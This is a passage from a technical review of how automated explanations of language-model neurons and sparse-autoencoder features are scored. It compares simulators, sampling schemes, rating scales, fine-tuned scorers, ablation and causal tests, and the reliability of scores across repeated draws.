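The right-hand column is $1 - (1 - p)^{25}$, the probability that at least one of the random inputs received a false label. It closely matches the observed results. The score fell when the sample contained a false label and otherwise stayed the same. For rare concepts, the sample almost never contained one, so the score almost never fell.

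In the extra-labels test on real units, correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for an average of 60 percent of units across the eight settings, compared with more than 99 percent on the full data. In the two settings based on a bird dataset, where every concept is present in at least 5 percent of the images, it fell for 93 and 94 percent of units. In the other six, including both GPT-2 models, it fell for between 45 and 51 percent. Rates this close to half suggest that sampling noise moved the score up about as often as down.

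Random labels might be an unrealistic substitute for a broad explanation, because a broad explanation's false alarms usually have something in common. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tried real categories from ImageNet, replacing each class with the smallest broader category that contains it. On the full data, the correlation fell for 99.6 percent of units. On top-and-random samples, it fell for 70 percent, compared with 47 percent for random extra labels in the same model. The switch to a real category may be easier to detect because the broader category can contain many times as many images as the original class, but top-and-random sampling still missed the change for almost a third of units.

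Another experiment separates the composition of the sample from its size. A top-and-random sample of 50 inputs is much smaller than the full dataset, so it could fail just because it is noisy. Oikarinen and colleagues took output neurons of an image classifier, whose correct explanations are known, and scored every neuron with every candidate explanation. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result:

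| Candidate explanations | Correlation, full data | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate classes | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |
| The same classes and broader categories | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Fifty inputs were enough to find the correct explanation among 1,000 separate classes. When the researchers added neurons and explanations for broader categories, the result on the small samples fell by more than half, while the result on the full data fell only slightly. The small samples could distinguish a correct explanation from an unrelated one, but often not from one that was too broad or too narrow. The latter distinction is harder to make, and it matters more for a language model's explanations, which are seldom about a completely different subject.

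#### What another coefficient would change

If the correlation coefficient were the cause of the reversal, replacing it should help. A common alternative is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also passes both label tests on the full data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall and the share of silent tokens that the simulator correctly predicts as silent, does not depend on the mixture at all. For the broad and narrow explanations, the measures give:

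| Measure | Broad, 5% active | Narrow, 5% active | Broad, 0.01% active | Narrow, 0.01% active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |

The F1 ranking reverses in the same way as the correlation ranking, because both measures depend on precision, which changes with the number of silent tokens. Balanced accuracy gives a stable ranking, but it always puts the broad explanation first, even when ten out of eleven predicted firings are false. In the simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, it failed the extra-labels test for concepts present in at most one in a thousand inputs, even with all 500,000 inputs. A measure sensitive to rare false alarms needs a sample that contains them in the right proportion, or a correction based on enough silent text to estimate their rate.

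The preference for broad explanations is therefore a fault of the sample, but the correlation coefficient also has faults that more text would not remove. It gives a few strong activations most of the weight, and it combines precision and recall into one number. On a million tokens of ordinary text, an explanation that covers half of the firings with no false alarms would score 0.71, and so would one that covers all of them with one false alarm per firing. The first explanation needs to be broader and the second more specific, but a researcher can't tell from the score which repair is needed.

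## How much the score depends on the simulator model

The calculations for broad and narrow explanations assumed a simulator that follows every explanation perfectly. Real simulators make mistakes when applying good explanations, and they sometimes guess what a vague one was supposed to mean.

### Mistakes and lucky guesses

Suppose that a careful reader predicts a unit's activations using only what the explanation says. Write $r_e$ for the correlation between the reader's predictions and the true activations, which is the score the explanation deserves. Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the reader's predictions and the simulator's. The simulator's predictions then consist of a multiple of the reader's predictions plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. If $r_u$ is the correlation between this remainder and the true activations, the simulation score is

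$$r = \rho\, r_e + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; r_u$$

The left term is the score the explanation would get if the simulator followed it exactly, reduced because the simulator departs from it. The right term is what those departures add to or subtract from the score. $r_u$ is zero if the departures are pure noise and positive if the simulator guesses well.

For the unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", take the vague explanation "'stop' in certain phrases". A reader who sticks to these words would predict the same activation on every "stop". A simulator might guess that "don't stop" is one of the phrases, just because it is a common one. With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

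| Explanation and simulator | $r_e$ | $\rho$ | $r_u$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise explanation, accurate simulator | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Precise explanation, weak simulator | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Vague explanation, simulator that guesses well | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

A vague explanation can get a higher score than a precise one if a weak simulator scores the precise one and a different simulator happens to guess what the vague one means. A person who later reads the vague explanation may not make the same guess.

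*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines a similar problem with explanations of text classifiers, where the simulator predicts which label a classifier will give to a text. The paper's hypothesis is that simulators mostly predict the correct label, which they can work out from the text, and make little use of the explanation. In many cases, adding explanations did not change the predictions. This shortcut is less of a threat to simulation scoring because neurons have no correct label for the simulator to predict. But a simulator could still use general expectations, for example that neurons respond more to unusual words than to "the".

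### Simulators in 2023

Bills and colleagues compared simulators of different sizes with human contractors. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger models were better simulators but had not reached human performance. Some of the low scores from 2023 may therefore reflect simulators that applied the explanations badly. Scores also fell steeply for larger subject models. Their units may be harder to explain, or the explanations may be harder for a simulator to apply, and the score alone does not show which.

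Researchers outside OpenAI often had to use weaker simulators, which makes their scores hard to compare with the original ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. They sampled GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release and had GPT-4 explain them again with the original prompt. The new explanations scored 0.23 on average.

The weaker simulator is one possible cause of this drop. Another is that OpenAI had refined its explanations in additional steps. Selection also contributes, because some of the neurons chosen for high scores got those scores by luck and tend to score lower in a repeat.

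The simulator may also suit some explainers better than others. With the best of Lee and colleagues' new prompts, GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 0.29 on this kind of neuron and GPT-4's averaged 0.23, although the researchers consider GPT-4 the better explainer. The two groups of neurons were separate random samples, but the difference is much larger than the standard errors. A GPT-3.5 simulator might apply explanations by a closely related model more accurately.

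### Five simulators on the same 400 neurons

A fair comparison of simulators has to give each one the same explanations and texts. Chen did this with the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. He gave GPT-4's explanations and the same texts to four other models: the commercial decision model Jev, the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two small open decision models called Laya.

| Simulator | Average correlation |
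|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, published predictions from 2023 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.125 |
| Laya, multilingual version (322 million parameters) | 0.012 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version (421 million parameters) | 0.000 |
| Jev with another neuron's explanation | 0.017 |

The explanations are the same in every row except the last, yet the averages range from zero to almost 0.2. A researcher who had only the Laya models would conclude that GPT-4's explanations had no predictive value.

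Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Chen had decided on this test after a pilot with 40 neurons, in which Jev's lead was too small to be statistically significant. The lead was significant in the full run, with or without the pilot neurons. Llama scored higher than GPT-4 on 182 neurons, and the difference between those two could be due to chance.

However, about 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead comes from telling strong texts from weak ones, and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens within a text. The lead is therefore not clear evidence that Jev is better at finding the tokens on which a neuron fires. Jev's average within-text correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.165 against GPT-4's 0.143, but more of the variation in its predictions lay between texts, so this advantage counted for less in the pooled score.

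The lead also disappears in rank correlation, where Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083. When Jev used four rating levels instead of ten, GPT-4's advantage in rank correlation was statistically significant. A high rank correlation is hard to achieve here because a neuron's activation is seldom exactly zero, so most of the ranks depend on small differences between weak activations, which few explanations describe. Still, Jev's advantage seems to be limited to the large activations, which dominate the Pearson correlation.

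Two differences in the information available to the simulators could also have favoured Jev:

- Jev reads the whole text before it rates a token, while GPT-4 used only the text up to that token. Chen repeated the test on 100 neurons with the later text removed, and Jev's average fell only from 0.185 to 0.182. Reading ahead therefore explains little of the lead. (On these 100 neurons, Jev's lead over GPT-4 was not statistically significant with or without the later text.)
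- OpenAI's data have been public since 2023, and Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data. Jev may have seen the explanations and activations during training.

The experiment does not show how much general-purpose language models have improved as simulators since 2023. Chen planned to test a current language model but did not, so GPT-4's old predictions are the only results from a large commercial language model.

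### What shuffled explanations reveal

The shuffled-explanation control gives the simulator another unit's explanation. A simulator that had learned to recognise likely firings without using the explanation would score just as well. On the 400 neurons, Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017, so nearly all of it depended on having the right explanation.

For 66 of the 400 neurons, about one in six, Jev scored higher in the control, with another neuron's explanation, than with the neuron's own. GPT-4's explanations of those 66 neurons gave Jev no measurable help on these texts.

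The random-offset windows for 49 sparse features provide a cleaner test, because Chen computed their activations for this study and no simulator could have seen them before:

| Simulator | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation | Features on which the right explanation scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

Both simulators clearly used the explanations. Llama is an open model with eight billion parameters and was run with OpenAI's original all-at-once method, so using explanations doesn't require a commercial model or a new read-out.

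Llama's score was not high in absolute terms, though. The rule that uses each feature's best single position scores 0.171 on average, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features, which is no better than chance. Jev beat it on 38.

A shuffled explanation is usually about a different subject, so the control shows that the simulator uses the general subject of the explanation, but not that it uses the details. A simulator that treated "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" as "stop" would still do far better with this explanation than with one about legal terms. A researcher could test whether the simulator uses the details by removing the condition about "don't" and "won't" and checking whether the predictions change.

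### Rating scales and prompt wording

The same simulator can also give different scores if the researcher changes the question. Jev answers one question per token by choosing from a list of levels. In the version with ten levels, these run from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance of the description". Chen compared several versions on 49 sparse features, using the longer passages that he had made by joining stored snippets, and some of them also on the 400 neurons:

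| Version of the question | Sparse features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.502 | about 0.18 |
| Four levels | 0.497 | 0.191 |
| Ten levels, each described in words | 0.476 | 0.197 |
| Ten numbers, with the descriptions given separately | 0.463 | – |
| Two levels, token identified only by its position number | 0.341 | – |
| Four levels, token identified only by its position number | 0.335 | – |

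Ten levels scored higher than two on neurons but lower than two on sparse features, though the difference between four and ten levels on sparse features was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This would make sense if sparse features are closer to being simply on or off, so that a finer scale adds little except noise. But the joined passages still contained a position cue, so they are not ideal for settling the question. Prompt length may also influence the choice, since a two-level question uses 69 input tokens and a ten-level question uses 165.

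Leaving the token's text out of the question had a much larger effect. The simulator then had to look the token up in the passage, which still contained every token with its number. The average with four levels fell from 0.497 to 0.335, and 41 of the 49 features scored lower. This drop of 0.16 is more than four times Jev's lead over GPT-4 on the neurons.

The task also differs slightly, since Jev's levels measure how well a token matches the description, whereas OpenAI's prompt is for predicting the neuron's activation. A unit may not fire most strongly on the most typical example of a concept. If a feature for Arabic script fires hardest on rare letters, a simulator that rates typicality will get the order of the strong activations wrong, and these have the most weight in the correlation.

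Stating the task more clearly may not help. In the classifier experiments of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the model did not improve its agreement with that model.

A weaker simulator can also fail to produce a usable number. In a trial with Llama, Chen looked for numbers among the 20 most probable tokens in each slot. In 21 of 100 texts, at least one slot had no number among them. For the full run, he raised the limit to 100 candidates and left out the 88 of 11,590 texts that still failed. Researchers who run a small model through OpenAI's code, which has a limit of 15 candidates, could get low scores partly because of how the code reads the model's predictions.

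By comparison, random variation between runs is a minor problem. When Chen sent the same questions to Jev again, fewer than one in ten predictions matched exactly, but the two sets correlated at about 0.995.

### Gains from fine-tuning

Training a simulator for the task can raise scores far more than choosing a larger model. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions of 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two simulators, the fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The larger model was not fine-tuned for the task and used the prompting method of Bills and colleagues.

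| Descriptions written by | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Prompted 70B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The automated explainer | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| A human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Switching simulators changes the average score by 0.21 or 0.23, depending on the explainer, while switching from the human expert to the automated explainer changes it by only 0.04 or 0.06, depending on the simulator. The automated descriptions score higher on average with both simulators.

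The fine-tuned simulator may score higher for reasons other than applying the descriptions more faithfully. It had trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. It had also helped to select the automated descriptions from 25 candidates per neuron, so the selected descriptions may suit it especially well. Choi and colleagues did not search for a better prompt for the larger model, which might have done better with one. They also warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns linking descriptions to activations that people would not understand, and then give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to a human reader. In the formula above, such patterns would raise $r_u$.

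The small scorer that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's snippets shows how a control can miss this problem. Its score on new features changed as follows when the explanation was missing or wrong:

| Condition | Share of the full score |
|---|---|
| Blank explanation | 12% |
| Another feature's explanation | 31% |
| Same architecture trained without explanations | 83% |

The test with blank explanations suggests that the scorer depends almost entirely on the explanation, but it may overstate this dependence. The scorer's training included no blank explanations, so the unusual input may have disrupted its predictions. The version trained without explanations did far better than the scorer did with blank ones. Jev, which is not known outside its developer to have been trained on these snippets, kept only 6 percent of its score when the explanations were shuffled.

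In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the method of Choi and colleagues to fine-tune a simulator for sparse features rather than neurons, training it on Neuronpedia's explanations of features in Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,550 held-out features, Neuronpedia's explanations scored 0.433, and explanations from a model trained to imitate them scored 0.456. The imitations may score higher because they correct errors in individual explanations, or because they use standard wording that the simulator handles well, but we can't tell which from the simulation score alone.

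### Comparing scores across papers

If two papers used different simulators, a difference between their scores is weak evidence of a difference in their units or explanations. "Simulation" can also refer to different tasks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash to score sparse features of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Their average scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, depending on the collection of text. These scores are much higher than Jev's 0.331, but the scoring prompt asks for one number from 0 to 10 for each text, which is a different task from finding the active tokens in it. The paper nevertheless describes the predictions as token-level. Li and colleagues make a prediction for each token, but they compute a correlation for each text and average the results instead of pooling all tokens.

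van der Ben and colleagues also measured how consistent the scores are when one part of the procedure changes. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When they reworded the explanations, it was 0.86 for Pythia-160M and 0.93 for a second model. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, it was about zero for both. The exact wording of an explanation therefore mattered little to the simulator, while the choice of examples decided which features looked good. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent.

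They kept the scoring model fixed, so these percentages do not include the effect of changing it. Their checklist for future papers includes the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability, but not the scoring model. Changing the simulator moved the average for the same 100 neurons from 0.38 to 0.61, so papers should also report the simulator's name and version, the prompt, the rating scale and the score with shuffled explanations.

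It would be convenient to convert one simulator's scores into another's, but the results for Jev and Llama suggest that no fixed conversion exists:

| Texts | Jev | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama's score as a share of Jev's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 neurons, top-and-random sets | 0.197 | 0.125 | 63% |
| 49 features, random-offset windows | 0.331 | 0.194 | 59% |
| 49 features, stored snippets | 0.478 | 0.386 | 81% |

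On the short stored snippets, Llama appears to be nearly as good as Jev. On longer natural text, it falls well behind.

Changing the simulator may affect two methods' scores more than it affects which method scores higher. Choi and colleagues' automated descriptions beat the human ones with both simulators, and Oikarinen and Weng's weighted explanations still scored higher when they switched to a less closely related simulator. Both teams rescored the competing explanations with the second simulator on the same kind of data. Other researchers can do the same only if a team publishes its explanations, evaluation texts and true activations, as OpenAI did in 2023.

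## Do high scores track good explanations?

The shuffled-explanation control and the label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues show how a score changes when someone deliberately spoils an explanation, but not whether the highest-scoring explanations are good. Checking that requires a standard other than the correlation, such as the subject model's output, people's judgments, or new sentences that test the explanation.

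### Ablation scores and human preferences

Bills and colleagues made two such comparisons when they introduced the method, and both came out in its favour. One used ablation scoring. Write $m(x)$ for the subject model's normal output probabilities on a text $x$, $m(x; s)$ for its output with the calibrated simulated activations in place of the real ones, and $m(x; \mu)$ for its output when the neuron stays at its average activation $\mu$. The ablation score is

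$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } D\big(m(x; s),\, m(x)\big)}{\text{average of } D\big(m(x; \mu),\, m(x)\big)}$$

Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the constant activation changes it by 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8.

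Explanations with higher correlations also had higher ablation scores on average, but at a correlation of 0.9, the average ablation score was only about 0.6 on top-and-random sets and 0.3 on random-only sets.

Some agreement follows from the mathematics. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If the output were equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, the ablation score would be close to

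$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \mu)^2}$$

which is essentially R-squared. After calibration, R-squared equals $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.9 would give an ablation score of about 0.81. The measured averages are lower. Perhaps the simulator's errors tend to fall on tokens where the output is more sensitive to the neuron, or the calibration fits the test texts less well.

Ablation scoring also uses the same texts and the same predictions as the correlation, so it misses the same false alarms.

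For the other comparison, Bills and colleagues asked people to rate and rank five explanations of the same neuron. The raters saw the scoring texts with the activations highlighted. They tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart.

This is good evidence that the score can help choose between explanations of one neuron. It is weaker evidence that an explanation scoring 0.6 for one neuron is better than an explanation scoring 0.4 for another, because the raters did not compare explanations across neurons. The raters also judged explanations using the scoring texts, so their ratings, like the scores, could miss false alarms on other texts.

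### Testing what an explanation claims

Huang and colleagues avoided the scoring texts altogether. They took the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, about 1,700 neurons or the top 0.6 percent, and sampled 300 of them. For each one, they built two sets of sentences:

- To find false alarms, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the explanation is right, the neuron should fire on all of them.
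- To find missed firings, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fires. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each passage fits the explanation.

The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent of them valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones. They counted any activation above zero as a firing.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fit its explanation (a precision of 0.64), and the explanation covered half of the neuron's firings (a recall of 0.50). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations were still much less accurate than a correlation of at least 0.8 suggests. For an on-or-off unit in long text, this precision and recall would give a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.50} \approx 0.57$.

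Because GPT-3.5 writes the examples, this method can measure precision without a search through millions of tokens, but it counts rare and common examples equally. If a neuron fires on "red" and "blue" but not on "magenta", the failure on "magenta" lowers the measured precision as much as a failure on a common color word would, although it would cause far fewer false alarms in ordinary text.

Part of the gap arises because the scoring texts include so few random excerpts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one in a thousand excerpts contains "2001", five random excerpts have only a 0.5 percent chance of including it, so the score would usually not reflect the mistake.

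Weak activations are another reason for the gap, because they count fully in the recall but hardly affect the correlation. Bills and colleagues said only that an explanation with a score above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. Such an explanation could still have poor recall over the neuron's full range of activations.

The simulation score also failed to rank the 300 explanations by accuracy. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. With 300 neurons, the standard error is about 0.06, so the result is compatible with no relation. But every score in the sample was between 0.8 and 1, and a relation that holds over the whole range can disappear in such a narrow part of it. The result suggests that an explanation scoring 0.95 is no more likely to be accurate than one scoring 0.82, but it does not show that the same is true of scores as far apart as 0.9 and 0.2.

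#### The kinds of error

Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This may be because a rule about spelling is less ambiguous than a phrase such as "related to", which appears in more than 30 percent of the explanations in OpenAI's release. Huang and colleagues give the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Some of the measured errors therefore depend on how GPT-3.5 interpreted a vague explanation.

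One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it often failed to fire on weekdays without "on" before them. The explainer had apparently picked out the weekdays in phrases such as "on Wednesday" but not the role of the preposition.

For another neuron, the explanation mentioned "small or minor changes". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "minor turning point" and "major turning point". The neuron's activations were similarly distributed for both versions. Of 100 explanations that missed some firings, at least six missed firings on the opposite of the concept they described.

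Most missed firings were on text unrelated to the explanation, though this text often had a common theme of its own. That fits with neurons being polysemantic, so recall might be higher for sparse features. Huang and colleagues tested only neurons, so we can't tell from their results.

They also asked whether several neurons with similar explanations would together track a concept better. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of $N$ neurons, chosen either by their explanations or at random, and measured its F1 score:

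| Neurons used | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations added almost nothing. A classifier can combine many unrelated neurons into a fairly good detector of a concept, so a group's success is weak evidence that the individual explanations are right.

#### Whether the neurons affect the output

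A neuron can fire on years without the model using it to process years. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses such a neuron by copying activations from one run of the model to another. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They record a neuron's activation in the run with 2000 and insert it into the run with 2023. If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, it should now output 2001.

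They applied this test to groups of neurons and to concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27 percent of the total. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already solve, each with 256 pairs of prompts. For each task, they compared three ways of choosing a given percentage of neurons: by explanation score, at random, and by how well the activations matched the concept on the test inputs.

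Neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. Choosing neurons by activation had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs themselves. Still, the result shows that suitable neurons existed and that selecting by explanation score missed them.

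The agreement between correlation and ablation scores is consistent with this result because the two experiments measure different things. Ablation scoring divides by the effect of the neuron being replaced, so a neuron with a tiny influence on the output can score 1 if the simulated activations reproduce that influence. Huang and colleagues asked whether neurons have enough influence to change an answer, and they found no task in which a single neuron did. The failure reflects how the model spreads its computation over many neurons, as well as any faults in the explanations. Whatever the cause, someone who wants to edit a model cannot rely on a high score to identify the neurons worth changing.

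### Comparing dictionaries

Researchers also use simulation scores to compare how easy different kinds of sparse autoencoder are to explain. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. The paper compared it on Google's Gemma 2 9B model with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest values, and Gated autoencoders, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is.

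The comparison covered 154 autoencoders from three layers and three places within each layer, with several levels of sparsity. The researchers scored 1,000 features from each autoencoder, using Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator.

The average score rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues stress that the averages don't capture how widely scores vary within each design. With around 50,000 features per design, even a tiny difference can be statistically reliable. If the scores within a design have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is about 0.001. But a reliable difference may not be due to the design, because the researchers pooled autoencoders with very different levels of sparsity, and how often a feature fires can affect its score.

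Human ratings were also similar for all three designs. Five people judged whether each of 405 features was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it had one main meaning, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". But each design had only 135 ratings, so a difference of less than about 12 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers could easily go unnoticed. Both methods rated the designs roughly equal overall, but this does not show that their results would match on individual features.

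#### The untrained autoencoder

The most informative comparison was with an untrained control. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a JumpReLU autoencoder with random initial weights and applied it to the residual stream, the main channel through which the model's layers pass information, at layer 20. Each of its "features" is a random mixture of the model's internal values, with small results set to zero. These features scored markedly lower than those of trained autoencoders, but their average score was clearly above zero.

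Unlike the shuffled-explanation control, the untrained-autoencoder control replaces the features with random directions and gives each one its own explanation. A positive score means an explainer can find something predictive even in a random direction, for instance because that direction gives high values to a few related words.

The choice of texts probably made this easier. The simulator predicted activations on the same sequences Gemini Flash had used to write the explanation, though it did not see the true values. If a random direction peaked on "harbour" and "1987" in those sequences, an explanation listing both would score well, even if it failed on every other text. Scoring on held-out texts would show how much of the control's score came from such coincidences.

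A positive average score is therefore weak evidence that training has found meaningful features. The relevant comparison is with the score of an untrained autoencoder, measured with the same texts, explainer and simulator. Even this comparison tests only whether the trained features are easier to describe. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that it is unclear how well their interpretability measures reflect an autoencoder's usefulness for other tasks, such as controlling a model.

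### Whether a feature keeps its score

Small differences between dictionaries also raise the question of whether a feature would get the same score if someone repeated the procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues test this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

Their main measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), has the formula

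$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the features' long-run average scores have a variance of 0.04. If repeated measurements of a feature's score have a variance of 0.01 around its average, the ICC is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and one measurement is a good guide to the next. If the variance between repeated measurements is 0.16 instead, the ICC is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, and a high score is mostly luck.

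The researchers also checked whether the same ten features came out on top each time. They divided the observed overlap by the overlap expected from random choice, so a value of 1 means that the top ten is no more repeatable than a lottery:

| What changed | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Top-ten overlap, Pythia | Top-ten overlap, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
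| Text collection | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Explainer model | 0.568 | 0.435 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 | 28.2 | 43.8 |

For Pythia, the value of 28.2 means that about seven of the ten best features remained in the top ten after rewording. When the draw changed, the top-ten lists shared less than one feature on average.

Van der Ben and colleagues found the rankings unstable even between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text. Differences between text collections are harder to interpret because a feature for programming terms, for example, might deserve a high score on code and a low one on Wikipedia. Such specialisation is a less convincing explanation when both collections are general.

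#### Five draws of the same feature

The researchers made five draws for each feature. In each draw, they picked ten sequences at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, then wrote and scored a new explanation. One Pythia feature received the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of its five draws, with scores of 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Since the explanation was the same, the differences must come from the texts or from the simulator's predictions on them.

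An ICC of −0.021 may look odd, since a share of variance cannot be negative. The estimate can fall below zero because it involves subtracting the variation within features from the variation between them. In this experiment, part of the variation within features came from shifts that affected all of them together:

| Draw | Average score, Pythia | Average score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
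| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.995, although the models and their features are different. Independent sampling for each feature would have made the averages similar across draws, so something about each draw must have affected nearly every feature in both models. The code may have picked the same ranks from every feature's pool of 100, in the same order each time. If the simulator also tended to give higher numbers to texts in certain positions, all the scores in a draw could rise or fall together.

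Such a shift lowers the ICC that van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, even when the order of the features doesn't change. Based on the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs, the average correlation between two draws without the shift would be about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The shift therefore explains why the ICCs are negative, but not why the rankings are so unstable. The overlap of the top tens, which a common shift can't affect, is also no larger than expected by chance.

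These numbers may not apply to other forms of simulation scoring. All the sequences in the pool activate the feature strongly, and under the published prompt the simulator predicts one number per text. If the test contained only such sequences, the simulator would have to predict which of ten strongly activating texts activates the feature most, and an explanation seldom contains that information. In Chen's split-half checks, which held the explanations fixed and included some inactive texts, rankings were far more consistent for token-level scores. The near-zero reliability is therefore a reason to be cautious about this protocol and to test others.

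#### Stable averages and unstable rankings

The average score can stay the same from one run to the next even when the ranking of the features changes. If three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 in the next, the average is 0.6 both times, but the first feature has dropped from best to worst.

Van der Ben and colleagues found something similar when they changed the explainer. On Pythia, explanations from Gemini Flash scored 0.740 on average and those from GPT-4o mini scored 0.753, but the ICC was 0.568 and only about four of the ten best features were the same. The choice of explainer therefore affects which individual features someone would pick to study or to steer a model with, although the averages alone could suggest that it doesn't matter.

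Pythia's averages were also fairly close across text collections, despite an ICC near zero. But they varied widely between draws, from −0.124 to 0.522, so a researcher who used a single draw could have got the average badly wrong too.

Differences between autoencoder designs were small by comparison. On Pythia, a standard autoencoder averaged 0.756 and a Matryoshka one, which is trained to reconstruct the model's state from nested groups of features, averaged 0.602. On Apertus, the Matryoshka design scored higher, at 0.675 against 0.637. The appendix attributes 2 percent of the variance on Pythia to design and 50 percent to the draw, and 3 and 47 percent on Apertus. The main text gives different figures for Pythia, with less than 7 percent for design and 59 percent for the draw. The appendix shares add up to about 100 percent without counting differences between features, so they show only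 the relative sizes of the sources included, not their shares of all the variation in scores. They also come from only three designs and a partly overlapping set of experiments, and van der Ben and colleagues call them approximate.

#### Reliability and validity

These experiments test whether a score repeats (reliability), not whether it measures the quality of an explanation (validity). A score could repeat perfectly and still favour explanations that are too broad. In the example of the years 2000 and 2001, almost every small sample would give the faulty explanation the same perfect score.

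Low reliability does limit validity. If the random errors in a score are unrelated to another measure of quality, the correlation between the score and that measure can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For the ICC of 0.568 for a change of explainer, the limit is 0.75. For a reliability of 0.12, it is 0.35, so even a score that measured the right thing on average would be a poor guide to which features have good explanations.

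Averaging over several draws helps if there is at least some consistency to build on. If one draw has reliability $\rho$, the average of $m$ draws has reliability

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

A researcher would need about eight draws to reach 0.5 at 0.12, and 24 draws at 0.04. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest 0.5 as the minimum for interpreting scores. They recommend repeating the random draw before comparing architectures, and treating a selection of top features as unreliable if its overlap is less than twice that expected by chance.

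## Scoring methods suited to sparse features

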